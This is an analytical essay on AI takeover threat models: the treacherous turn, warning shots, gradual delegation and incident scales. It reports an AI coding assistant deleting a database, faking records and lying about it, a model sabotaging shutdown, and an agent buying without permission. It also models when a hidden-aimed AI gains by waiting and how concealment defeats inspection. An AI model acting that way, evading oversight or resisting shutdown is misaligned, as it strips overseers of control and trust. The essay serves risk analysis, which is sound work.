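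To seize power without warning, an AI would have to hide its reasoning too, because developers can inspect a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Bostrom replies that a smart enough AI would realise this and adjust its thinking, but that is much harder than giving polite answers. Models would also have to learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they became able to take over. The first serious attempt could then succeed, even though every ability had improved gradually. If models instead become ambitious before they become careful, people should see failed attempts first.

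An opponent of the view has to refute only one of the four conditions. If each had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 24%. They are probably not independent, because a system that understands its training is more likely to be able to protect its aims from that training and to hide them. The chance of all four holding would therefore be higher than 24%.

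### What an observer might still find

If the view is right, test results will be good and may keep improving until AI seizes power. Weaker systems may cause many incidents before then, and defenders of the view could treat the Hugging Face intrusion as one of them. They should say beforehand which systems they consider capable enough to wait until they can seize power. Otherwise they could dismiss any system that gets caught as too weak, and no incident could count as evidence against their view.

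An AI's preparations to seize power might leave traces even if its behaviour did not. In the second history of the grid company, the AI had to obtain passwords and copy itself to outside servers before it could lock out the engineers. An auditor could have looked for access that no task required, unexplained computing time, or payments to unfamiliar suppliers. An AI that people had already given everything it needed would leave fewer such traces.

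Most such traces would have innocent explanations. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of finding unexplained passwords if the AI is preparing to seize power and a 5% chance if it is not, because companies sometimes lose track of passwords. An observer who initially saw a 1% chance of a hidden plan should raise that estimate to about 6% if the audit finds some, which is enough to justify an investigation but not to conclude that a plan exists. If the audit finds none, the estimate should fall only to about 0.7%. These figures are invented, but a clean audit would typically have a weak effect whenever the auditors expected to miss most of what a careful system did.

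Evidence might also exist inside the model. Neural networks represent what they are processing as patterns of numerical activity, and researchers can look for patterns linked to deception or to the belief that a test is under way. The best opportunity may come early. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher discusses what Bostrom calls the "conception of deception", the brief period after an AI first works out that it should hide its aims and before it hides that thought. Bostrom thinks the AI might close this gap quickly by disguising its planning as some harmless process. But it could not erase a record that someone else had already stored, so keeping records of every model's internal activity from the start of training would let investigators search for the thought later, provided they knew which patterns represented it.

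### Can a theory that predicts silence be tested?

Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning to a defence of belief in God. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people cannot infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems so. Bostrom similarly argues that people cannot infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. If good behaviour is never evidence of safety, Danaher argues, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be a dangerous intelligence waiting to act. He sees two ways to respond. One is to reject the treacherous turn as absurd, much as people ignore David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove that there will be another. The other is to accept that a superintelligence really would be this hard to judge, which would be a further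 reason for caution about building one.

The comparison with Hume is weaker than it looks because, unlike the sun, a strategic system might behave differently when it is watched. The four conditions limit which machines the theory applies to. Watson, for example, had no known long-range aims and no understanding of its own position, so the argument gave people no reason to suspect it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. The essay argues that dismissing this is like suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison the staff. The plot is logically possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu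 run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but that does not make their argument wrong.

The cookie example relies on our knowing that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has a comparable record for highly capable AI systems, so much of the dispute is about how often training produces hidden aims. Barnett and colleagues have a better argument when they ask why there should be a sharp line between systems too weak to resist people and systems too strong to stop. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. If AI passes through a similar middle stage, developers will have time to notice and correct problems, as they have with successive chatbots. The treacherous turn is most plausible if systems in that middle stage can already hide their aims.

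Defenders of the view can reply that they make testable claims about each condition. A theory can also be testable against one rival and not another. The treacherous turn and safe adoption both predict polite chatbots, so seeing more of them doesn't favor either view. The two views differ on whether models trained by current methods acquire lasting aims of their own, which experiments can address.

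One proposed experiment would remove a model's reason to wait for a better moment to seize power. Developers truthfully tell the model that they are about to delete it and all its copies, and offer it something it values if it admits to hidden aims. A model that had been waiting should then either resist or accept the deal. A confession would be strong evidence of hidden aims, unless the model was inventing what the developers wanted to hear. Calm acceptance of deletion would be some evidence against hidden aims, but weaker evidence if the model expected a successor to share its aims, doubted the offer, or had learned in training to accept shutdown regardless of what it wanted.

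Someone could explain away every such result by saying that the model concealed its aims even better than expected, and then the objection would be right. But this excuse has a limit, because a system cannot conceal its aims before it is able to. If repeated searches found no hidden long-range aims in models too weak to hide them, that would be evidence against the view, though limited evidence, since such aims might appear only in more capable models. Developers can find out which models are too weak by planting a known aim and asking inspectors who have not been told what it is to look for it. Starting with the first generation in which good inspectors regularly fail, a clean inspection would be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

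## The view that failed attempts will come first

Some researchers who take the seizure pathway seriously still expect people to notice the danger in advance. They think AI systems will deceive people in small matters before large ones, and that some will try to seize power too early and fail. Much of the case for this view comes from the comments under Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), a post arguing that nearly identical AI systems with the same hidden aims could wait and act together.

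### Small deceptions and failed coups

Hubinger's main critic in the comments objected that the argument required a sudden jump in ability, from one generation of AI systems that could barely deceive anyone to the next, which could carry out a treacherous turn together. If abilities grew gradually instead, there should be a stage at which systems tried to deceive people but did it badly and got caught. The critic also doubted that the systems would pursue similar goals. Developers may start from similar models, but they fine-tune them (train them further) for very different jobs, which could change those goals.

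Hubinger replied that fine-tuning mostly specifies which task a sufficiently general system does, and that his argument did not require a jump, only that systems be able to coordinate. The critic then listed five ways a warning might arise, and the two disagreed about how many of these would become rarer if the systems had the same aims.

| How a warning might arise | Rarer with shared aims? The critic | Rarer with shared aims? Hubinger |
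| --- | --- | --- |
| A system too incompetent to have real aims does something bad, which makes it clear that abler systems built the same way would deceive people | No | Unsure, and doubts that it counts as a warning shot |
| A misaligned system carries out a deceptive plan badly and gets caught | No | Yes, because a coordinated attempt is harder to get wrong |
| A capable misaligned system expects its developer to replace it, so it tries a plan that will probably fail | No | Yes, because the replacement would probably have similar aims |
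| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | No | No, but doubts that it counts, because the system has done no harm |
| Another AI system demonstrates it | Yes | Yes |

The second row matters most for an outside observer. Hubinger thought that if a model was too clumsy to hide its deception, its developer would catch it in training and not release it. The critic saw no reason to assume that a system able to deceive could also hide that it was deceiving, and counted a discovery during training as a warning. Hubinger then agreed that much of their dispute was about the meaning of the term. He still thought that understanding reactor meltdowns in a laboratory was different from having Chernobyl as an example.

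A third participant defended Hubinger, arguing that AI systems might learn to deceive people and judge their chances before they were able to take over, in which case their first attempt would succeed.

The critic asked why such systems would not try smaller deceptions, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. The third participant answered that the executive would find out and shut the AI down, so a sensible system would hold back. The critic replied that, by the same reasoning, people would never deceive anybody until they could take over the world. In fact, people lie for modest gains, often misjudge the risk, and sometimes get away with it.

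The third participant's best counterexample was a mutiny. Sailors who plan to seize a ship keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown slowly. The critic accepted this and agreed it was plausible that the first AI to try to take over the world would succeed.

This concession narrows the view considerably, as the critic's rough probabilities show. Those probabilities assume that progress is gradual, that AI systems capable of each kind of damage already do a significant amount of work, and that nobody has yet solved the problem.

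| Severity of the warning | The critic's example | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to an ordinary crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
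| An attempt at taking over the world | The attempt fails | 20% |

The last figure leaves out attempts that only other AI systems could stop, on the grounds that people would already have lost control. The critic offered the figure as a guess about something unlikely that could not be ruled out. So the view mainly predicts fraud, sabotage and other crimes by AI. On these numbers, someone who waited for a failed coup before believing in the danger would probably never see one.

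### When waiting pays

Whether an AI with hidden aims would act early depends partly on what it expects to lose by waiting. Suppose it can make one attempt to seize power. If it tries now, it succeeds with probability p₀. If it waits, a later attempt succeeds with probability p₁, but only if its aims survive until then, which has probability s. Waiting gives the better chance when

s × p₁ > p₀

If an AI's chance of seizing power is 5% now (p₀) and 60% later (p₁), waiting gives it a better chance whenever the probability that its aims survive until then (s) exceeds 8.3%. An AI that expected to become much stronger would therefore wait even if its developers were very likely to change its aims first. If p₁ is only 10%, s has to exceed 50%.

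These figures are invented, and the calculation makes the strong assumptions that failure ends the AI's chances for good, that success is worth as much later as it is now, and that the AI knows all three probabilities. The risk that a rival could act first or an investigator could discover the plan would lower the value of waiting, just as a low s does.

Developers replace their models often, which can lower s quickly. Suppose the AI would have to wait through several replacements to reach the 60% chance, and each new model has a 50% chance of sharing the AI's aims. After three replacements, s is 12.5% and waiting is still better. After four, s is 6.25% and the AI does better to try now. But if each new model has an 80% chance of sharing the AI's aims, waiting is better for up to eleven replacements. Much of the disagreement in the comments is therefore about how likely each new model is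 to share the AI's aims. Hubinger expected successors to inherit similar aims, which keeps s high. His critic asked why the *wrong* aims in particular should come out the same each time, and nobody has measured how often they would.

An AI that is unlikely to seize power also has less reason to avoid small crimes. If s and p₁ are both 10%, waiting gives it a 1% chance of eventually seizing power, so it would lose very little if exposed and might as well steal what money it can. The argument for total silence is strongest for an AI that wants everything and expects to get it. It is weaker if a modest sum would partly satisfy the AI's aims, because the AI then has a reason to steal that sum now.

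### Who would try first

The calculation so far is for an AI that judges its chances correctly. Suppose that an attempt now has a 5% chance of success, a later attempt has a 60% chance, and the AI's aims have a 50% chance of surviving until then. Waiting gives it a 30% chance of succeeding with its aims intact, so a well-informed system would wait. A system that wrongly put its present chances at 40% would try at once, and would fail 19 times out of 20.

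If many systems make independent errors in judging their own abilities, the first to try to seize power will tend to be those that most overrate themselves. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item. This is a reason to expect failed attempts first even if most systems with hidden aims are patient, since one overconfident system is enough to produce an early failure.

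The effect is weaker if the systems are near copies, because they would tend to make the same mistake. But if they all overestimated their chances, the result would be a large failed attempt that would be hard to miss. Developers' efforts to stop their models from misbehaving are a more serious complication. If their controls catch clumsy attempts but become less effective as models improve, the first attempt to get past them may come from a system capable enough to succeed. The earlier attempts would still have happened inside the company, but outsiders would learn of them only if the company kept records and published them.

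Uneven abilities also make early failures more likely. A system might be excellent at writing code but poor at judging what people will notice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion. People found out and quickly contained the damage.

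Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the assistant had discovered deception as a way to stop people from intervening. That may be right, but language models also make false statements without any plan, and they can cover up a mistake without having an aim that outlasts the task. The case is good evidence that an AI system can do harm and clumsily obscure it, but much weaker evidence that the system would have gone on to seek power if nobody had caught it.

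### A scale for incidents

If failures do come first, somebody has to collect them and judge whether they are getting worse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attempted this with a framework published in February 2026, which specifies seven kinds of behaviour to look for.

| Indicator | What the AI does | What an observer might find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming | Pursues misaligned goals covertly while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records; invented justifications |
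| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or settings with weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily a person can be influenced |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs through lies or omissions | Different outputs in controlled tests and in real use |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Resistance to deactivation; a return to old behaviour after a safety update |
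| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeks access, tools or human help beyond what it may use | Unexpected network connections; unusual requests for permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an objective that nobody intended | Success in training followed by failure in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment during use | Declining truthfulness or compliance with safety rules |

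The seven cases in the framework vary widely in how relevant they are to a seizure. In one, a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin had instead learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had always been. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. This is goal misgeneralisation, but it was not covert. The self-preservation case is closer to the seizure pathway. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models. This suggests that confusion about which instruction mattered more explains only part of the behaviour.

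The framework then sorts the evidence into six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

| Level | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several research findings on the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators together; growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
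| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that actively undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; or an AI successfully pursuing misaligned objectives on its own, with effects that cascade through connected systems |

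The important line is between Levels 3 and 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the framework's three authors, distinguishes the two by whether people can reverse what is happening. They still can at Level 3, but at Level 4 that ability "may start to break down". The framework's own wording is blunter and defines its threshold as the point beyond which nobody can restore the systems to a safe state without destructive measures.

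However, reversibility and the listed criteria can imply different levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in the case of the deleted database, which are deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm, so it meets several of the criteria for Level 4, but it was a single incident and the company could recover. If any one criterion is enough, this case, which involved a coding assistant, put the world at Level 4 in 2025, but if an incident has to be part of a widespread pattern, it belongs at Level 2. The wording allows both readings, and a government that tied emergency powers to Level 4 would want to decide beforehand which one applies. The framework does not assign a current level.

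This view is also partly built into the scale. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect control to slip away gradually, and the scale is most useful if events move through it one level at a time. In a treacherous turn, the most capable systems might give no sign above Level 1 or 2 and then bring about Level 5 directly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in that systems may already be in use at scale by the time anyone declares Level 4, and may act faster than people can respond.

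### Warnings that people explain away

Incidents help only if people treat them as warnings. A warning shot, by definition, stops short of the worst outcome, so anyone who doubts the danger can describe the incident as a minor bug that the developer has since fixed, and can often point to the fix. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's interview that people often dismiss troubling behaviour in working systems as "glitches". Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to continue.

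If an event counts as a warning shot only when it convinces people, then the claim that warning shots will convince people is true by definition and has no predictive value. Someone who expects warning shots to prevent a takeover has to say in advance what one would look like.

People discussing Hubinger's post proposed different tests for what counts as a warning. One suggested that somebody would have to die or millions of dollars be lost, because a warning was meant to alert people whom ordinary evidence had not persuaded. Hubinger's own test was whether a model in real use caused obvious harm *because of* the problem in question. For deception, a released model would have to misbehave while actively trying to avoid detection. His critic's test was whether an event could bring experts to agree, which a laboratory discovery might do without hurting anyone.

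A well-known example from a boat-racing game shows how much these tests differ. The agent learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. This harmed nobody, so the example fails the first two tests. The critic called it a minor warning about badly specified rewards, but also weak evidence, because specialists already knew that such things happened and many experts doubted that AI of that kind would ever become very capable.

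Deaths and large losses would get attention, but people might blame whoever was using the AI, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's bioweapon example. Expert agreement has the opposite weakness, because experts might identify the cause correctly while governments did nothing. Hubinger's test is the most useful of the three for telling the pathways apart, because it requires investigators to trace actual harm to a system's concealed behaviour. To do that, they would need the system's records and access to the model itself.

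An effective response must also address the cause of the failure, and none of the tests covers this. Governments have tightened the rules for nuclear power after accidents, and engineers could identify which valves and procedures had failed. But retraining an AI that had embezzled money might stop the embezzling without changing the aim behind it.

### Growing severity and competence

On this view, AI misbehavior will become more severe and more competent before any AI succeeds in seizing power. Sloppy lies should come first, then frauds that work for a while, then sabotage that takes real planning. Each stage should last long enough for people to notice it.

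The number of incidents is a poor test of this view, because it will rise as more people use AI even if the systems get no worse. The rate per task is a better test, and the competence of the attempts is more informative still. Observers could measure competence by how many steps an attempt involved, whether the system tried to avoid detection, and how long the attempt went unnoticed.

It also matters which systems cause the incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak systems to misbehave visibly too, so another clumsy failure by an old model fits both views about equally well. If one of the most capable models made a serious attempt to seize power, and investigators traced it to the model's own aim, that would fit this view much better, because Yudkowsky and Soares would expect such a model to know to wait. If only older models caused serious incidents while the newest ones behaved perfectly,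 defenders of this view would have to credit better training, and they would need independent evidence that the training had worked.

Rising competence would alarm even people who had predicted it. Suppose operators discover the first frauds within an hour, later ones within a week, and the latest only after three months. The trend would confirm that failed attempts come first. It would also mean that a growing number of undiscovered attempts were under way at any given moment.

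## The view that AI is first given authority and later turns it against people

An AI that embezzles money for three months before anyone notices probably had legitimate access to the accounts, because someone at the company decided that access would make it more useful. Some researchers therefore treat delegation and seizure as two stages of one process, in which people give AI systems authority because the systems are helpful, and some of the systems later use that authority against them.

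### From slow drift to sudden breakdown

The best-known account of this kind is *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It describes a slow loss of direction, followed by a sudden breakdown among systems that people already rely on. Christiano doubts that a catastrophe would begin with one malicious machine taking its creators by surprise.

The slow part happens because AI is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error to reduce reported crime, because reports are easy to count. It could do so by preventing crime, but also by discouraging people from reporting it. For a while people can fix such problems by choosing better measures. Eventually society becomes too complex for them to follow, and they need AI to fix the problems too. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

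The sudden part requires systems that seek influence. Influence could help them with many different goals, but Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would mostly behave well while people could still stop them. Occasionally one might still fail badly, for example if an automated company ran off with its customers' money.

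The systems' incentives change once so many of them could fail together that people would not recover. Christiano expects such a failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock, which makes it worse and causes more systems to go wrong. This can happen without the systems having agreed on a plan.

An invented example shows why it matters that the failures are correlated. A country relies on 100 AI systems, each of which fails on 1% of days, and its engineers can cope with ten failures at once. The chance that more than ten systems fail on a given day is about six in a billion if the failures are independent, but 1% if a shared flaw makes all the systems fail together. An inspector who tested each system separately would measure the same failure rate in both cases.

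Christiano also describes a version with no visible destruction. Military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same kind of system.

### How long the slow stage would last

In the comments under Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the wording misled readers. A Vox article had described the slow part as people becoming irrelevant, but Shulman thought the scenario ends with AI systems controlling military force. Christiano agreed that a takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps within about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

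Shulman went further and argued that the stage in between would be unstable. People who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while those who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right, delegation alone would rarely be the final outcome, and an observer would have little time to study its trends.

Christiano's short gap between the two stages depends on extremely rapid AI progress near the end. With slower progress, a society might stay in the first stage for decades. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he did not think either stage was the most likely future.

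### What happens to early disasters

Christiano, Andrew Critch and Daniel Kokotajlo have written other stories that begin with a slow handover. The stories differ in how the handover ends and in how much trouble people see beforehand.

| Story | Handover | End | Small disasters beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI suddenly becomes far more capable | Little or none | Sudden takeover | Few, because there is no time for them |
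| Christiano's slow loss of direction | Slow | No takeover; human influence fades | Few that are obvious |
| Christiano's correlated failure | Slow | Sudden breakdown during a crisis | Increasingly serious, unless people stop small failures early |
| Christiano's later story about faked evidence | Slow | AI systems seize the sensors that people use to judge them | Frauds, such as a factory's AI colluding with its auditor; people patch each one |
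| Critch's "Production Web" | Fairly slow | AI-run companies use up resources that people need to live | Clear signs of danger, which profits lead people to ignore |
| Kokotajlo's race | Slow | One system pulls ahead and overpowers everyone | Not central to the story |

The stories of the correlated failure, the faked evidence and the race clearly combine a slow handover with a fast end. The first two are most dangerous if small repairs work on weak systems but stop working on strong ones. Each success would give people a reason to hand over more, so the systems would have far more authority by the time the repairs failed. If repairs always worked, people could correct AI as they went along and avoid catastrophe, and if they never worked, repeated disasters might lead people to stop building such systems. Christiano warns that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never get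 a medium-sized warning.

Both this view and the view that failed attempts will come first expect early trouble, but on this view the early trouble can make the later danger worse. Small disasters could also do direct damage that leaves a society less able to respond. For instance, if an AI adviser misled a government into a terrible policy, voters might learn that AI is dangerous, but they might also stop trusting the officials who would have to regulate it.

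### When only a trigger is missing

There may be a period between the slow stage and the sudden one when nothing has gone wrong yet but one failure would be enough to start the sudden stage. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems and related risks, calls this a *state of vulnerability* in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues reviewed 130 works for the playbook and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate a cost. They then divided outcomes into three grades.

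| Grade | What happens | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily stop | Losses below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two; eight of the twelve scenarios |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and maximal harm, such as human extinction | Four of the twelve scenarios |

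In one Deviation, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which set $1 billion as the threshold for a cyberattack on data to count as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

The grades suit sudden disasters much better than slow handovers. They are meant to reflect both how severe an outcome is and how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. An outcome that cost little but lasted forever would not fit naturally on the scale. The delegation pathway could end that way, with a growing economy that nobody can direct. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope, and they list low-severity, high-persistence scenarios as a subject for future research.

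The state of vulnerability is more useful here because it concerns access rather than damage. A society is in this state when an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a Bounded or Strict loss of control if something triggers it. People might create this state by putting capable systems in charge of important infrastructure, or an AI might create it by gaining access nobody meant it to have. Apollo Research notes that both could happen together.

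The trigger might be an AI's own unintended goals, but Stix and colleagues also include what they call pure malfunctions. In their example, older GPT models that were asked about one rare string of characters explained the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless in a chatbot, but a comparable fault in a system that ran a power grid could cause a sudden loss of control that looked from outside like a seizure of power, even though no AI had sought it. A sudden loss of control after years of delegation would therefore not be enough to show that a system had been hiding its aims.

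Stix and colleagues argue that a society in this state should expect to lose control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. The strength of this argument depends on whether the yearly risk falls. A 1% chance of a disastrous trigger each year gives about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the total chance stays below 2% however long the society lasts. Stix and colleagues could reply that such steady improvement is unlikely, since every change in a system's abilities or access alters the risk.

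Wars could make both the access and the trigger more likely. The main hypothesis about loss of control in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is that such conflicts make people more likely to deploy misaligned AI and give it risky access, and less able to detect and limit the harm. The evidence for these mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the paper's claims about escalation and terrorism. If these mechanisms are real, Christiano's moment of crisis would come just when people had relaxed their limits on AI.

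### Authority and incidents together

An outside observer can try to estimate how much authority AI systems have and how many overt incidents they cause. Neither estimate is very informative without the other.

| | Few overt incidents | Many overt incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low AI authority** | Early or cautious use | Unreliable systems that people can still do without |
| **High AI authority** | Delegation, concealed seizure or safe adoption | Unreliable systems that people may be unable to do without |

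The four views interpret these situations differently.

| View | Low authority, few incidents | Low authority, many incidents | High authority, few incidents | High authority, many incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be given power | The process has barely begun | Failures may slow the handover | People may be losing influence quietly | People keep failing systems because they depend on them |
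| AI will seize power without warning | A capable system may be waiting for more access | Weak systems are failing while capable ones wait | A capable system may have nearly all it needs | Weak systems are still failing, which says little about the strongest |
| Failed attempts will come first | Systems with hostile aims are rare or too weak to try | The warnings have come in time | Fairly reassuring, if investigators have looked hard | The warnings have come, but acting on them is expensive |
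| AI will be given authority, then turn it against people | There is little to turn against people yet | People can learn cheaply, unless repairs hide the cause | Only a trigger may be missing | A shock could spread from one system to the next |

High authority with few incidents is the hardest case to interpret, because delegation, a concealed plan to seize power and safe adoption could all produce it. Tracking how a society moves through the table helps only a little. In Christiano's account, incidents might rise, then fall as people repaired them, while authority kept growing. A society whose engineers had really solved the problem would follow the same path. Airliners, for example, became much safer as they became more automated.

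The number of incidents people hear about can also fall *because* AI has gained authority. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies are handing AI research to their own AI agents. It distinguishes doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, such as whether to release a model. Companies have handed over the least in decision-making. But when AI agents review other agents' work, people see only what the reviewers pass on. If the reviewers missed or concealed problems, people would see fewer incidents as AI gained authority, even though the company was no safer.

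Delegating AI research to an AI system could also lead directly to a seizure of power. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent with hidden aims could influence how the company trains its successor, then sabotage the tests that might reveal the result. The successor would have similar aims and be more capable. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) assumes three conditions for this scenario: the company uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is willing to scheme. Outsiders can use company reports and published tests to estimate how far the first two hold, but they would have trouble detecting scheming, and the developer might too.

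Pistillo and colleagues call the AI agent incidents of 2026 the first real-world series of Bounded losses of control. They describe Bounded events as ones that *could* significantly affect national security, whereas the 2025 playbook sets the boundary at a loss of about $1.4 billion. Their test may therefore make 2026 look worse than the playbook's would. Anyone using the grades to follow a trend would have to apply the same test every year.

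### Would a hostile AI need to seize power?

If people are going to give an AI most of what it wants, taking the rest by force may not be worth the risk. Suppose the authority that people would willingly grant lets the AI achieve a share *f* of its aims. An attempt to seize power would achieve all of them with probability *p*, and would leave it with nothing if it failed. An AI that simply maximised its expected success would try only if

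p > f

Suppose the grid company's AI has one hidden aim, to run as much of the network as possible. If the company would give it 90% of the network anyway, it should attempt a seizure only if its chance of success is above 90%. Now suppose it instead wants to divert all the electricity to its own computers. The company would never agree to that, so *f* might be 2%, and even a 5% chance of success would be enough.

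Delegation can therefore make seizure either less or more likely. If an AI's aims are close to what people are already granting, delegation raises *f* and gives the AI less reason to seize anything. If people would always block the AI's aims, delegation leaves *f* low and raises *p*, because an AI that already runs the power stations doesn't have to break into them. Such an AI could turn on people while much less capable than an AI with no delegated authority would need to be.

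Authority may also be worth less to an AI if people can take it back. Uuk and colleagues summarise an argument by Ajeya Cotra in which a deceptive model seizes power so that it can permanently decide its own future rewards. Such a model would still have a reason to seize power after people had given it almost everything.

The predicted break might then be very small. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai imagines countries that let AI-run companies merge because merging makes them more efficient. Eventually one AI controls a whole economy, gains a decisive advantage and turns on people. By then it might have little left to take, and if its aims never clashed with an instruction, there might be no break at all.

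The AI would be most likely to clash with people when they tried to change something. In the first history of the grid company, the regulator's order to put hospitals first has no effect because nobody knows how to make the system follow it. An AI with hidden aims might have ignored the same order because it preferred to keep the data centres running. The two failures would look the same from outside. If people had granted an AI all its power, it would not meet the definition of the seizure pathway, and the case would look like delegation throughout, although the AI had been hiding its aims.

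### Delegation as a measure of exposure

Figures such as AI's share of decisions may show that people are losing control. If this view is right, they also indicate how much harm a hostile or faulty system could do. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 2% each year, and that such a failure becomes a catastrophe 1% of the time when AI has little access and 20% of the time when it has a lot. Greater access then raises the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.02% to 0.4%, even if the AI systems' goals stay the same.

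Evidence that people are handing over power therefore can't rule out a later seizure, even if every step was voluntary and nothing has gone wrong, because a seizure could begin with the same trend. A low level of delegation is more reassuring, since it limits both the danger of a seizure and the gradual danger from delegation itself. But people can count only the access they know they have given, and an AI might have obtained more.

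## Whether rising AI shares and rarer human override show lost control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment don't separate uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. For example, a company where AI writes all the code has delegated a great deal, but its programmers may be able to do more than ever. The objection also applies to several of the figures Kulveit and colleagues want, such as AI's share of GDP, and to *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and government.

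Sorting AI uses by type is only limited help in judging whether people have lost control. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports a February 2025 estimate by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, that 57% of use was augmentation, in which AI works with a person, and 43% was automation, in which AI does the task directly. But someone who asks Claude to translate a menu has automated the whole task without losing any control. A minister who discusses a budget with Claude for hours and then adopts every suggestion would be counted under augmentation.

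### AI's share of the work

Some of the most detailed figures on AI's share of work come from Anthropic and cover its own research. The company uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its research using internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company found Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

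Under the definition, Claude can "lead" a task without choosing the direction of the research, although the word suggests otherwise. Claude would get this rating if a researcher decided what to investigate, checked every result and threw away the bad ones. It would also get it if the researcher only glanced at the results and approved them. The rise to 26% is therefore strong evidence that Claude does more of the work, but it is very weak evidence about who controls that work.

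Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Someone decided to accept that code, but the percentage doesn't show how carefully they checked it.

The only outside check so far came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, which studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to unpublished results and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, but saw signs that autonomous contributions might soon matter more. This is consistent with the 26% figure if supervision at AL4 is real. However, before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR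 warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to its employees', which may eventually give outsiders a better view.

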